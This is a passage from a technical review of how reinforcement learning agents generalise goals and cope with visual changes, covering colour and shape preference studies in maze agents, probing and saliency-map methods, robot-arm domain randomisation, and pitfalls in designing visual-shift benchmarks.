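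In another test, these agents chose between a red line and a green or blue one, and some reached the red line more than 80% of the time. That is more than a full preference on the researchers' scale, so these agents seem to have avoided the other line, perhaps treating it as a wall. A yellow line, like a green one, is bright in the green channel. If some agents had learned to avoid anything bright in that channel, they would avoid the yellow line too and end up at the red gem. This is a conjecture, but the researchers could test it by checking whether the agents that avoid green lines are the ones that choose the red gem.

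### Rare agents among 512

The agents in each of these experiments differed only in their training seed. To look for rarer effects of the seed, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to find the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair.

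Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two others did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, as if they did not use the blue channel, the only one in which white and yellow differ. Agent-2505 had no colour preference in any test and stayed capable throughout. Agent-2875 did worse than an agent acting at random when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

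The researchers found these agents by searching a large table of results for unusual values, and any such search will turn up some by chance. But with 1,000 levels per test, a strong preference cannot be a sampling accident. Agent-6406 preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, though each time by only a few percentage points, and the researchers acknowledge that this pattern is probably an accident. The other unusual results appear to be real differences between agents trained by the same procedure, and a study with only a few training seeds would probably have missed them.

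### Twelve goals and 276 pairs

Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied a few goals and many seeds, whereas *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied many goals and few seeds. Its training goals were 12 objects that combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The tests added one colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs.

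The agents moved through random mazes of 8 by 8 squares and received images of 128 by 128 pixels. They gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained 12 agents, each on a single goal. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red and black goals, which gave 96 twice-trained agents. Agents that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze brought the total to 298. Brown and Young tested every agent 100 times on each of the 276 pairs of objects and recorded whether it reached one object, the other or neither within 200 steps.

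Nothing in training had required these agents to choose between unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each object gets a score for a given agent, and the difference between two scores determines how often the agent should choose one over the other. In its simplest form, the rule is

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

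Under the rule, how often an agent chooses A over B and B over C determines how often it chooses A over C. If it chooses A over B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If it chooses B over C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. The odds of A over C must then be the product, 12 to 1, which means the agent chooses A about 92% of the time. A single score per object cannot describe an agent whose choices don't follow this pattern.

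Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, 89.7% of these predictions were correct. The agents' preferences were therefore largely coherent, even between objects they had never seen.

The researchers compared colours and shapes by averaging the scores of all objects that shared a feature. Agents' preference for their goal's shape usually carried over to new objects more strongly than their preference for its colour, but this varied with the goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black goals relied on shape, which makes sense because the walls were also black.

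Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew and it learned the new feature less well. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had little to gain from learning the shape.

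### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. They call the method latent policy gradients. It describes an object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 everywhere else. What the agent has learned is summarised by ten other numbers, w, the latent variables. The value of an object to the agent is

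v = φ · Sw,

where S is a 10-by-10 table of numbers, the same for every agent. It determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects another. When a maze contains objects a and b, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is

e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1).

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

The model then imitates training. With only the goal in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−v). Simulated training adjusts w in small steps to increase

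J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards some randomness, so that the simulated agent never becomes perfect, and τ sets how much randomness there is. The direction of steepest increase is

∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

Each step therefore moves w along the same line, Sᵀφ, until the first factor reaches zero, which happens when v = 1/τ. From a starting point w₀, the result is

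w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

Training thus moves w just far enough to raise the goal's value to 1/τ, and a second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced. This explains the traces of earlier goals, because training on a red cross does little to the parts of w that made blue diamonds valuable. It also explains why agents trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross only weakly prefer crosses. The red cross already gets much of the value it needs from its colour, so w has only a short distance left to move.

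Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value to the behaviour of all 298 agents. That makes 57 numbers in total, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million. The diagonal of the table SSᵀ gives the strength of each feature. For the features of the training goals, the values are:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
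| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The four shapes average 6.2 and the three colours 3.6. Excluding black, which the agents could confuse with walls, raises the colour average to 4.7. The shape average is still higher, but by less, and the diamond scores lower than either red or blue.

The fitted formulas predict how an agent will choose in a cue-conflict test. For an agent trained on a red cross and offered a blue cross and a red plus, they give the blue cross a value of 0.57 and the red plus a value of −1.02. The agent should therefore reach the cross first in about 57% of episodes, the plus first in 12%, and neither in the rest. For an agent trained on a red diamond and offered a blue diamond and a red plus, the values are −0.24 and 0.49, so it should reach the diamond first in 23% of episodes and the plus first in 48%. The model thus predicts that the first agent will favour shape and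 the second colour, much as Brown and Young observed.

Across all agents and pairs, the model correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 87.7% of cases, again excluding near-ties. A version that considered only the most recent goal was correct in 77.3%, which confirms that earlier training matters. The order of the stages matters less, since a version that treated both goals as learned at the same time was correct in 87.1%.

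When Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the model's accuracy fell to 79.0%. Leaving them out does not change which object the model favours, so the fall must come from a change in which pairs count as near-ties. If an agent reaches one object in 6% of episodes and the other in 2%, the difference is 4 percentage points across all episodes but 50 points across the episodes in which it reached either one. The lower figure therefore includes more pairs in which the agent rarely reached either object, and those are probably harder to predict.

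The researchers measured these accuracies on the same agents they used to fit the model. However, when they fitted it to three quarters of the training histories and tested it on the rest, its average error hardly changed. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the behaviour of agents with two stages fairly well.

### Why the two studies give different answers

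Brown and Young found that shape usually outweighs colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the answer depended on the colour of the line and on the training seed. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Training goals | Yellow, red or white line | 12 combinations of colour and shape |
| Width of a maze square in the agent's image | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
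| Network | Residual convolutional network (IMPALA) | Three convolutional layers |
| Training steps | 10 million | 3 million per stage |
| Agents per training set-up | 100 or 512 | 1 |

No experiment has changed these one at a time, so any explanation of the disagreement is partly conjecture.

Resolution probably matters little here. Low resolution could explain why shape had so little effect in the original maze, where an object covered a few pixels at most, but the objects in the two later studies were nearly the same size.

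The choice of colours is a more plausible explanation. Yellow shares one channel with red and another with green, and the reversals in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results depend on this overlap. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each use a single channel, so their mazes have no equivalent of a yellow goal that splits into a red and a green part. But black goals were visible in these mazes, so the floor must have been lighter than black. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as dark crosses in the green channel. An agent that used only this channel would treat them alike and seem to prefer shape, for the same reason that some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents did. The fitted model counts against the idea that agents could not tell red from blue at all. In that case, training on one colour should have raised the value of the other, but the model gives a slightly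 negative link between them.

The choice of shapes may also matter. In Brown and Young's model, a cross is two and a half times as strong a feature as a diamond. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained all their agents on lines, so we cannot tell from their results whether a more distinctive shape would have outweighed colour. The studies also summarise preferences differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report direct choices between two objects, while Brown and Young compare features by averaging over every object with a given colour or shape.

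Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to their convolutional network, and cite two earlier studies in support. Ritter and colleagues tested networks trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A typical network matched objects by shape rather than colour 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another. Ritter and colleagues attribute this partly to ImageNet's labels, which reflect how people group objects. In the second study, *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), Feinman and Lake taught networks names that depended only on shape. When the names depended on colour instead, the networks developed a colour bias, and needed fewer examples to do so.

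Experiments that did not favour shape in training have found the opposite of what Brown and Young's explanation suggests. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) describes an agent with a convolutional network that learned words in a simulated world. After learning eight colour words and eight shape words, the agent treated new words as colour words. It developed a clear shape bias only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words.

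In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on simple shapes against a black background. Colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the correct label perfectly, so the networks could use any of them, much as an agent trained on a yellow line could use its colour or its shape. When the cues disagreed in tests, all three types of network, each trained ten times, overwhelmingly followed colour. Scimeca and colleagues argue that colour is simpler to compute, so many more settings of a network's weights implement a colour rule than a shape rule.

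A convolutional network therefore does not guarantee a preference for shape. Classifying images is a different task from navigating a maze, but both maze studies also used convolutional networks and reached different conclusions. Their networks differed, which might have affected the results.

Brown and Young trained one agent per set-up, so the difference between the red cross and the red diamond could also be partly due to the random seed. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 networks that differed only in their seed. The networks were almost equally accurate, but their preference for shape varied, with a mean of 63% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Brown and Young's averages over many goals are more reliable, because every colour and shape appears in many training histories.

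A direct comparison would require training both networks on the same goals in the same mazes, with many seeds. If Brown and Young's network still recognised its goal mainly by shape when the goal was a yellow line, and the other network did not, the architecture would be the likely cause of the difference. If both networks recognised crosses mainly by shape and lines mainly by colour, the likely cause would be the choice of goal object.

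## What do the tests show about an agent's internal representations?

A cue-conflict test shows which object an agent goes to, but not how its network arrives at that choice. Suppose that an agent trained to reach a bed fails after someone repaints the house and replaces the bed. At least three explanations are possible:

- The network no longer detects the bed, so nothing in its hidden layers indicates where the bed is.
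- The network still detects the bed, but the layers that choose actions do not respond.
- The agent never used the bed. It found its way by something else, such as the colour of a wall, which has now changed.

All three can produce the same success rate, and even the same choices in every state, so the theorem of Cherepanov and colleagues cannot distinguish between them. But they need different remedies. For example, better image processing would not help an agent that never needed to find the bed.

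It helps to divide the network into two parts:

π(o) = ψ(φ(o)).

The encoder φ turns the image o into a list of numbers, called activations, and the controller ψ turns these into an action. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) counts the convolutional layers as the encoder and everything after them as the controller. Where to divide the two is partly a matter of choice, because training adjusts all the layers together.

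### How to tell the explanations apart

A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact, such as the distance to the bed, from the activations of a frozen network. Researchers fit it on some images and test it on others. When the images' appearance is changed, it is useful to test the probe twice, once as fitted on the original images and once after refitting it on the altered ones.

After a recolouring, an agent can fail even though its encoder still detects the relevant object, because the controller cannot use the new form of the encoder's output. Suppose that the encoder in a platform game outputs two numbers. In the original colours, the first is the distance to the next pit and the second is 0. After a recolouring, the first is 0 and the second is the distance. The controller jumps when the first number is small, so it now jumps all the time. A probe fitted on the original colours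 also fails, but a probe refitted on the new colours recovers the distance perfectly. If the refitted probe also failed, the distance would probably be missing from the encoder's output.

A probe can show that information is present in the network, but not whether the agent uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by running the network on two images and copying some activations from one run into the other. If the action changes to suit the object in the image the activations came from, the agent uses those activations. A third test retrains only the later layers. If performance recovers, the encoder still supplies enough information for the task, although the retrained layers may use it differently than before.

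| Explanation | Refitted probe on altered images | Copying the object's activations between original images | Retraining only the later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object not detected | Fails | Changes the action | Helps only if other cues are enough |
| Object detected, but later layers do not respond | Succeeds | Changes the action | Helps |
| Object never used | May succeed or fail | Has no effect | Helps if the encoder supplies a usable cue |

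Probing a network and swapping its activations can give different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that corresponded to the objects, but swapping the activations of those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

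A probe may also fail because it is too simple to read information that is present. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) found that linear probes recovered the game state poorly from PPO agents, though it calls this result preliminary. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed learned simulators of Atari games rather than policies. In one layer, a linear probe for the ball's position did worse than always guessing the average, with an R² of −0.27, but a small neural network reached 0.91, so the layer did encode the position in a form that the linear probe could not read.

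*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) used probes to separate "perception gaps", where the agent's network does not encode the state it needs, from planning gaps, where it does. The tasks used symbols instead of images. Of 106 perception gaps found with a linear probe, 103 remained when a small neural network replaced it, so few of them arose because the linear probe was too simple.

### What saliency maps can and cannot show

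Researchers have often tried to find out what an agent uses by drawing a saliency map, which marks the pixels that influence its action. One common method covers or blurs a small patch of the image and measures how much the network's output changes:

saliency of the patch = ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖,

where F is the output, x the original image and x′ the altered one.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) applied this method to a strong Pong agent. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. The agent may still have used the ball. Blurring it may have little effect if the opponent's paddle provides the same information, as in the Pong shortcut, or if the best action is already clear in that frame.

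In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers used saliency maps and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own by editing games in Toybox. Unlike blurring a patch of the image, editing the game's state produces an image drawn by the game itself. The agents had learned with A2C, an algorithm related to PPO.

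In Breakout, the saliency map highlighted the area around a tunnel the agent had made through the bricks, which suggested that the agent aimed at tunnels. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. The agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels where it usually made them, but the map was not evidence of a general strategy.

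In Amidar, the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Because the game is deterministic, the agent could have learned to use the score as a guide to its position on a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues tested this with four edits:

- They reset the score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They changed it to a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
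- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and reduced it at every step.

Atrey and colleagues ran 50 games for each edit and examined the first 1,000 steps. The edits lowered the total reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died earlier. They single out the two edits that made the displayed score change erratically. Yet the score's saliency changed over time in nearly the same way in every version. The saliency map correctly indicated that the score mattered, but it did not show how the agent used the score or how much harm each edit would do.

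Changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in saliency, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.27 for maps that mask whole objects. The text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but the appendix table lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values seem to have been calculated as if 1,000 successive steps were independent observations, which overstates the evidence. Even the largest correlation, 0.27, accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

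Watching the agent play also suggested that enemies were more salient when near the player, as if the agent were watching for collisions, but an experiment did not confirm that nearness was the cause. In ordinary play, the maps that blur patches showed weak correlations between distance and saliency, from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, these maps showed no clear effect for four of the five, and the maps that mask objects showed almost no effect for any of them.

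These tests cover one algorithm and two games, so they do not show that saliency maps always mislead. They support using a map to choose the next experiment. Researchers still draw conclusions from maps, as in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compared five types of agent in the platform game CoinRun. In *Understanding RL Vision*, researchers also tested their analysis of a CoinRun agent by using it to edit the network, then checking which hazards made the edited agent fail.

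### Robot arms with a red target

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) tested agents under changes of appearance and examined their networks. They trained simulated Fetch and Jaco robot arms with PPO to reach a red ball. For some agents, they randomised the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every step. Half the agents also received joint readings, so only the other half were strictly pixel-based.

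The researchers trained five agents for each combination and tested them on a fixed set of target positions. The distractors were as wide as the target, and the cube was also the same colour. The table gives success rates.

| Arm | Randomised training | Joint readings | Unchanged | Yellow ball added | Blue ball added | Red cube added | Dim light | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | No | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
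| Fetch | No | Yes | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Fetch | Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fetch | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Jaco | No | No | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Jaco | No | Yes | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Jaco | Yes | No | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Jaco | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

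Without randomised training, the Jaco agents did much worse with a yellow ball in the scene than with a blue one. Yellow contains red and blue does not, so these agents probably looked for something large and red. The red cube reduced their performance just as much.

Randomised training protected agents well against distractors in this test, but not against every change. In dim light, the Jaco agents with randomised training and joint readings fell from 0.99 to 0.44. Without joint readings, Jaco agents mastered the randomised scenes but reached only 0.65 in the simulator's plain standard scene, which was evidently unfamiliar to them.

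The protection against the cube may also be weaker than the table suggests. In a further test, Dai and colleagues placed the distractor in nine positions and used only the best agent of each type. With the cube as the distractor, the agents from randomised training scored between 0.41 and 0.50. The scores varied little between positions, so the researchers conclude that position hardly matters, but they do not explain why the averages were much lower than in the main test.

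When the researchers made the arm invisible, the scores of nearly every type of agent fell almost to zero, including most of those with joint readings. The exception was the Jaco arm with randomised training and joint readings, which still scored 0.92. This is fairly direct evidence that the agent did not rely on seeing its arm and could locate it from the joint readings alone. The other agents' failures are less conclusive, because making the arm invisible also produces a very strange image.

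Saliency maps again matched behaviour poorly. Among the Jaco agents trained without randomisation, both types lost more than 70% of their success, but the map highlighted the red cube strongly for the agent without joint readings and only slightly for the agent with them. The maps also depended on how the researchers altered the image. When they blurred patches of it, some agents seemed to mistake the blur for the target, so the researchers instead covered each patch with the corresponding part of an average image.

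The network's activations under the different test conditions overlapped more after randomised training, in every layer measured. More overlap means that the network's response depends less on appearance. In the memory layer, the overlap scores ranged from 0.73 to 1.37 with randomised training and from 0.45 to 0.68 without it. This suggests that randomised training teaches the network to turn different-looking images into similar activations, rather than to handle each appearance separately. The scores may be distorted because they come from a two-dimensional projection of the activations.

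Dai and colleagues also reset individual layers to the random weights they had before training. The Fetch agents still worked after the final layer was reset. The earlier layers had apparently learned to produce activations that this random layer turned into the right actions. Such a network has no clean boundary between layers that detect the target and layers that determine the action.

None of these techniques reads the ball's position from the network, so they cannot show whether an agent that failed in dim light had stopped detecting the ball or still detected it but did not respond properly.

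### A maze agent that detects the cheese but does not always go to it

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner of the maze. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

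The network has a layer about halfway through with 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that seemed to track the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activations of those 11 channels with activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at a chosen junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's position, but they must also carry other information.

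Changing a single activation to a large positive value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Sometimes the agent ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. In about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted whether the agent would go to the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. So the network can register the cheese without the agent going to it, and distance helps determine whether the agent goes.

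Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected the same network and found no channel in the layer they examined that responded only to the cheese. This does not refute the earlier result, because they may have looked at a different layer and they relied on visual inspection, whereas Mini and colleagues also changed the activations and observed the effect.

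The maze experiment moved the goal rather than changing its appearance, but the same method would also work for a recoloured goal. Researchers could copy the goal's activations from a maze with a yellow line into one with a red line. If the agent then went to the line, the colour change must have disrupted the signal before that layer.

Robot policies can also detect an object without reaching for it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) studied π0.5, a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction. When the named object moved, the policy's attention followed it, but the arm could still go to the place that training had associated with the instruction. A shortcut from the words to the movement overrode the network's information about where the object was.

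### Is the fault in the encoder or the controller?

Ricciardi and colleagues trained separate agents to drive in a racing game with green, red or blue grass. The encoders for green and red grass produced very different activations for matching views of the track, so a controller trained with one encoder could not use the other directly.

Their remedy was to describe each image by its similarity to a fixed set of reference images, or anchors. If x is the list of activations for an image and a₁ to a_d are those for the anchors, the controller receives

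z = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_d)),

where cos measures the angle between two lists. Suppose that one encoder's activations are a rotated version of another's. Rotation leaves every angle unchanged, so both encoders give the same z. In practice the match is only approximate, but it was close enough to combine encoders and controllers from different agents without further training. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) instead estimates a transformation from one encoder's activations to the other's.

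The controller's driving rules therefore do not have to depend on the colour of the grass. But these experiments used an encoder already trained on the new colour, so they do not show that the original encoder still detects the track when the grass changes colour.

Retraining parts of a policy can also help locate its weaknesses. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) adapted a robot-hand policy using a few demonstrations. Small updates to the image encoder improved success on the stricter measure while the action module was frozen, but retraining the action module with the encoder frozen brought no benefit. This suggests that the weakness was on the visual side of the policy, though not necessarily in the encoder alone, because a module between the two kept learning in both experiments.

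*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) combined retraining with a probe but did not test a visual shift. The policy succeeded in 97.0% of attempts when all its parts were trained, and in 77.2% when the pretrained encoder was frozen and only the later parts were trained. A probe for details relevant to the robot's actions had an R² of 0.81 with the trained encoder and 0.24 with the frozen one. Training the later parts could not make up for detail that the encoder did not supply in usable form.

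In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) probed another robot policy for signs of approaching failure. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success from 57% to 17%. A linear probe of one hidden layer distinguished the steps just before a failure from other steps with a score of 0.972, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For failures under a shaking camera, the score was only 0.689, and the probe raised about three false alarms per normal episode. The probe detects that something is going wrong, but not whether the policy has stopped detecting the object or stopped responding to it.

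### A strong signal is not always an important one

Many studies of hidden layers examine which properties of a scene dominate the activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) showed that the dominant properties can be a poor guide to what a network computes. The networks in that paper were trained on labelled examples, not with reinforcement learning.

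In one experiment, a network was trained to compute two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in its last hidden layer.

An invented example shows how this is possible. Let e and d be the easy and hard features, independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, and let the activations be (3e, d). The easy feature contributes 9 to the variance and the hard feature contributes 1, so the easy one accounts for 90% of the total, although the next layer can recover both without error.

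Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it, so both difficulty and learning order mattered. Features present in fewer examples also accounted for less of the variation. Brown and Young saw a similar effect in the behaviour of their maze agents, which kept preferences from an earlier goal after training on a new one.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network used the representations they had measured. Shifting the activations along one feature's direction changed the network's output for that feature and not the other, unless the shift was extremely large. The output for the hard feature changed with a smaller shift. In the invented example, changing d takes a shift of 2 and changing e takes a shift of 6. A visual disturbance may therefore disrupt a weakly represented feature more easily, even if the network used that feature perfectly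 in training.

When networks had to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while residual networks, which add shortcut connections between layers, represented shape most strongly. Both types learned colour fastest. With three objects in the image and a different set of questions, both favoured colour and texture over shape.

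Brown and Young's plain convolutional network usually favoured shape. If the strongest signal determined what an agent pursues, one might have expected the network to favour colour. The tasks are too different for this to be a direct contradiction, but it is a reason not to infer an agent's goal from the size of a signal.

The same caution applies to studies that compare activations under different appearances. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) looked for images with similar activations in a task where a robot lifts a cube. DreamerV3 tended to group images by background, while the study's own method grouped them by the state of the task. DreamerV3's encoder therefore responds to the background, but it could also represent the cube accurately through a weaker signal that a search for similar images would miss.

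*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves an upper bound on how much performance a policy can lose, based on how far its activations differ between training and test images. If the activations hardly change, the loss must be small, but a large change may also be harmless if it affects only activations that the controller ignores.

Comparisons of an agent's activations also need matching images. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examined a common similarity measure that compares two sets of activations image by image. The measure gave the same result when comparing 1,024 images from training levels with 1,024 from new levels as it did when comparing two sets from training levels. It reflected how far into the episode each image came, not whether the level was new. Controlled visual shifts avoid this problem because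 researchers can render exactly the same state in both appearances and compare the activations directly.

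## Did the change really leave the task the same?

A low score under a new appearance counts against an agent only if the new images still show the information the task requires. The definition of a visual shift does not guarantee this, because it fixes the rules, rewards and starting states but puts no limit on the renderer. Even a renderer that painted every frame black would satisfy the definition. The theorem of Cherepanov and colleagues would still apply, and the induced state policy would choose actions with the same probabilities in every state because all states would look alike.

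It helps to split the drop in performance into two parts. Write J*(v′) for the highest expected return that any policy with the same inputs could reach under the new appearance v′. For a trained policy π,

J(π, v) − J(π, v′) = [J(π, v) − J*(v′)] + [J*(v′) − J(π, v′)].

The first bracket, if positive, is a loss that no policy could have avoided. The second is what the agent loses by responding badly to images that another policy could use. Nobody can calculate J* exactly for an Atari game, but the score of any policy that does well under the new appearance is a lower limit on it.

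The same reasoning applies to success rates. In KAGE-Bench, the blind rule that always runs right and jumps finishes 59% of episodes, and no filter can affect it. Trained agents averaged only 11% under the filters. Unreadable images could explain a fall to 59%, but not the further fall to 11%. Measured by return, however, the agents did better than the blind rule, averaging about −650 under the filters compared with its −5,000 or so, probably in large part because the game penalises every jump. All the agents in the filter tests trained without a filter, so the results do not show how well an agent could learn to play with one.

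### What reaches the agent

Standard Atari agents receive only the brightness of each pixel, so a change of colour may not change their input. For example, a dark red with the values (200, 0, 0) and a dark green with the values (0, 102, 0) both convert to a grey level of about 60 (0.299 × 200 and 0.587 × 102). If a researcher repaints a car from this red to this green and the agent's score stays the same, the researcher has learned nothing about robustness, because the agent's image did not change. Lightening the green to (0, 204, 0) is a subtler change to a person, who would still call the car green, but it doubles the grey level to about 120.

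In general, these agents cannot see a change of colour if

0.299 ΔR + 0.587 ΔG + 0.114 ΔB = 0,

where ΔR, ΔG and ΔB are the changes in red, green and blue. Blue counts least. Raising it from 0 to 255 adds only 29 grey levels, while the same change in green adds 150.

Some of JAXtari's ready-made modifications look very different to the agent than they do to a person. Phoenix and Tennis, for example, each have a greyscale version. If that version uses the same formula, a standard agent receives exactly the images it trained on, because the three weights add up to 1 and a grey pixel keeps its value. The modification then works as a control, and any change in the score must come from chance or a fault in the test. Phoenix also has a version with inverted colours, which turns a grey level Y into 255 − Y, so black becomes white but a medium grey hardly changes.

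Brightness can affect an object's apparent size. The standard preprocessing that Delfosse and colleagues use in JAXtari compares the last two frames and keeps the brighter value of each pixel. Suppose a car eight pixels wide moves one pixel between frames. If it is brighter than the road, the combined image shows it in both positions, so it looks nine pixels wide. If it is darker than the road, only the overlap stays dark, so it looks seven pixels wide. Repainting a light car black therefore also makes it slightly narrower in the combined image.

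Researchers can catch such effects by drawing the same game states in both appearances, applying the agent's preprocessing and comparing the results. This takes little computation and doesn't require running the agent.

### When an object disappears

A change of colour can also hide an object. If a ball is the red above and the field is the green above, a person can easily see the ball, but it does not appear in the agent's image. No policy could find the ball in such a frame, so a low score would not be evidence about the features the agent had learned.

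An object can vanish for other reasons, as the yellow line did when Procgen shrank its maze images. Designers sometimes hide objects on purpose. In Beamrider, the player steers a spaceship sideways, shoots enemies and evades their projectiles. JAXtari's "fog_of_war" covers the upper two thirds of the screen with opaque fog. The rules and rewards stay the same, so this is formally a visual shift, but the player has less time to react to approaching enemies.

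An object can also be visible but impossible to identify. The look-alike distractors in KAGE-Bench had exactly the character's colour and shape. A policy that saw several frames could work out which circle responds to its actions, but the agents saw only one frame at a time, so they had to rely on cues such as position. Some of their loss may therefore belong in the first bracket of the formula, although nobody has measured how much.

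### When a colour carries information

In Ms. Pac-Man, four ghosts chase the player. After eating a power pellet, the player can briefly eat the ghosts for extra points. Their colour shows whether they can be eaten, so giving them one permanent colour would remove information that the player needs.

An invented example shows the cost. Suppose that one ghost in five is vulnerable when the player meets it, that eating it earns 200 points, and that touching a dangerous ghost costs a life worth 500 points. A player who can tell the ghosts apart eats only the vulnerable ones and earns 0.2 × 200 = 40 points per meeting on average. If nothing distinguishes them, chasing every ghost yields

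0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 500 = −360,

so the best choice is to avoid them all and earn 0. The recolouring has put those 40 points out of every player's reach.

Swapping the two colours instead preserves the information, so a player who learned the new code could again earn 40 points per meeting. But an agent tested zero-shot cannot tell that the code has changed. If it follows the old code perfectly, it chases only the dangerous ghosts and averages −400. JAXtari contains such a swap for Q\*bert, which exchanges the colours of the enemies and the items worth collecting. Another Q\*bert modification swaps the colours of the cubes, although the aim of the game is to change every cube to a target colour.

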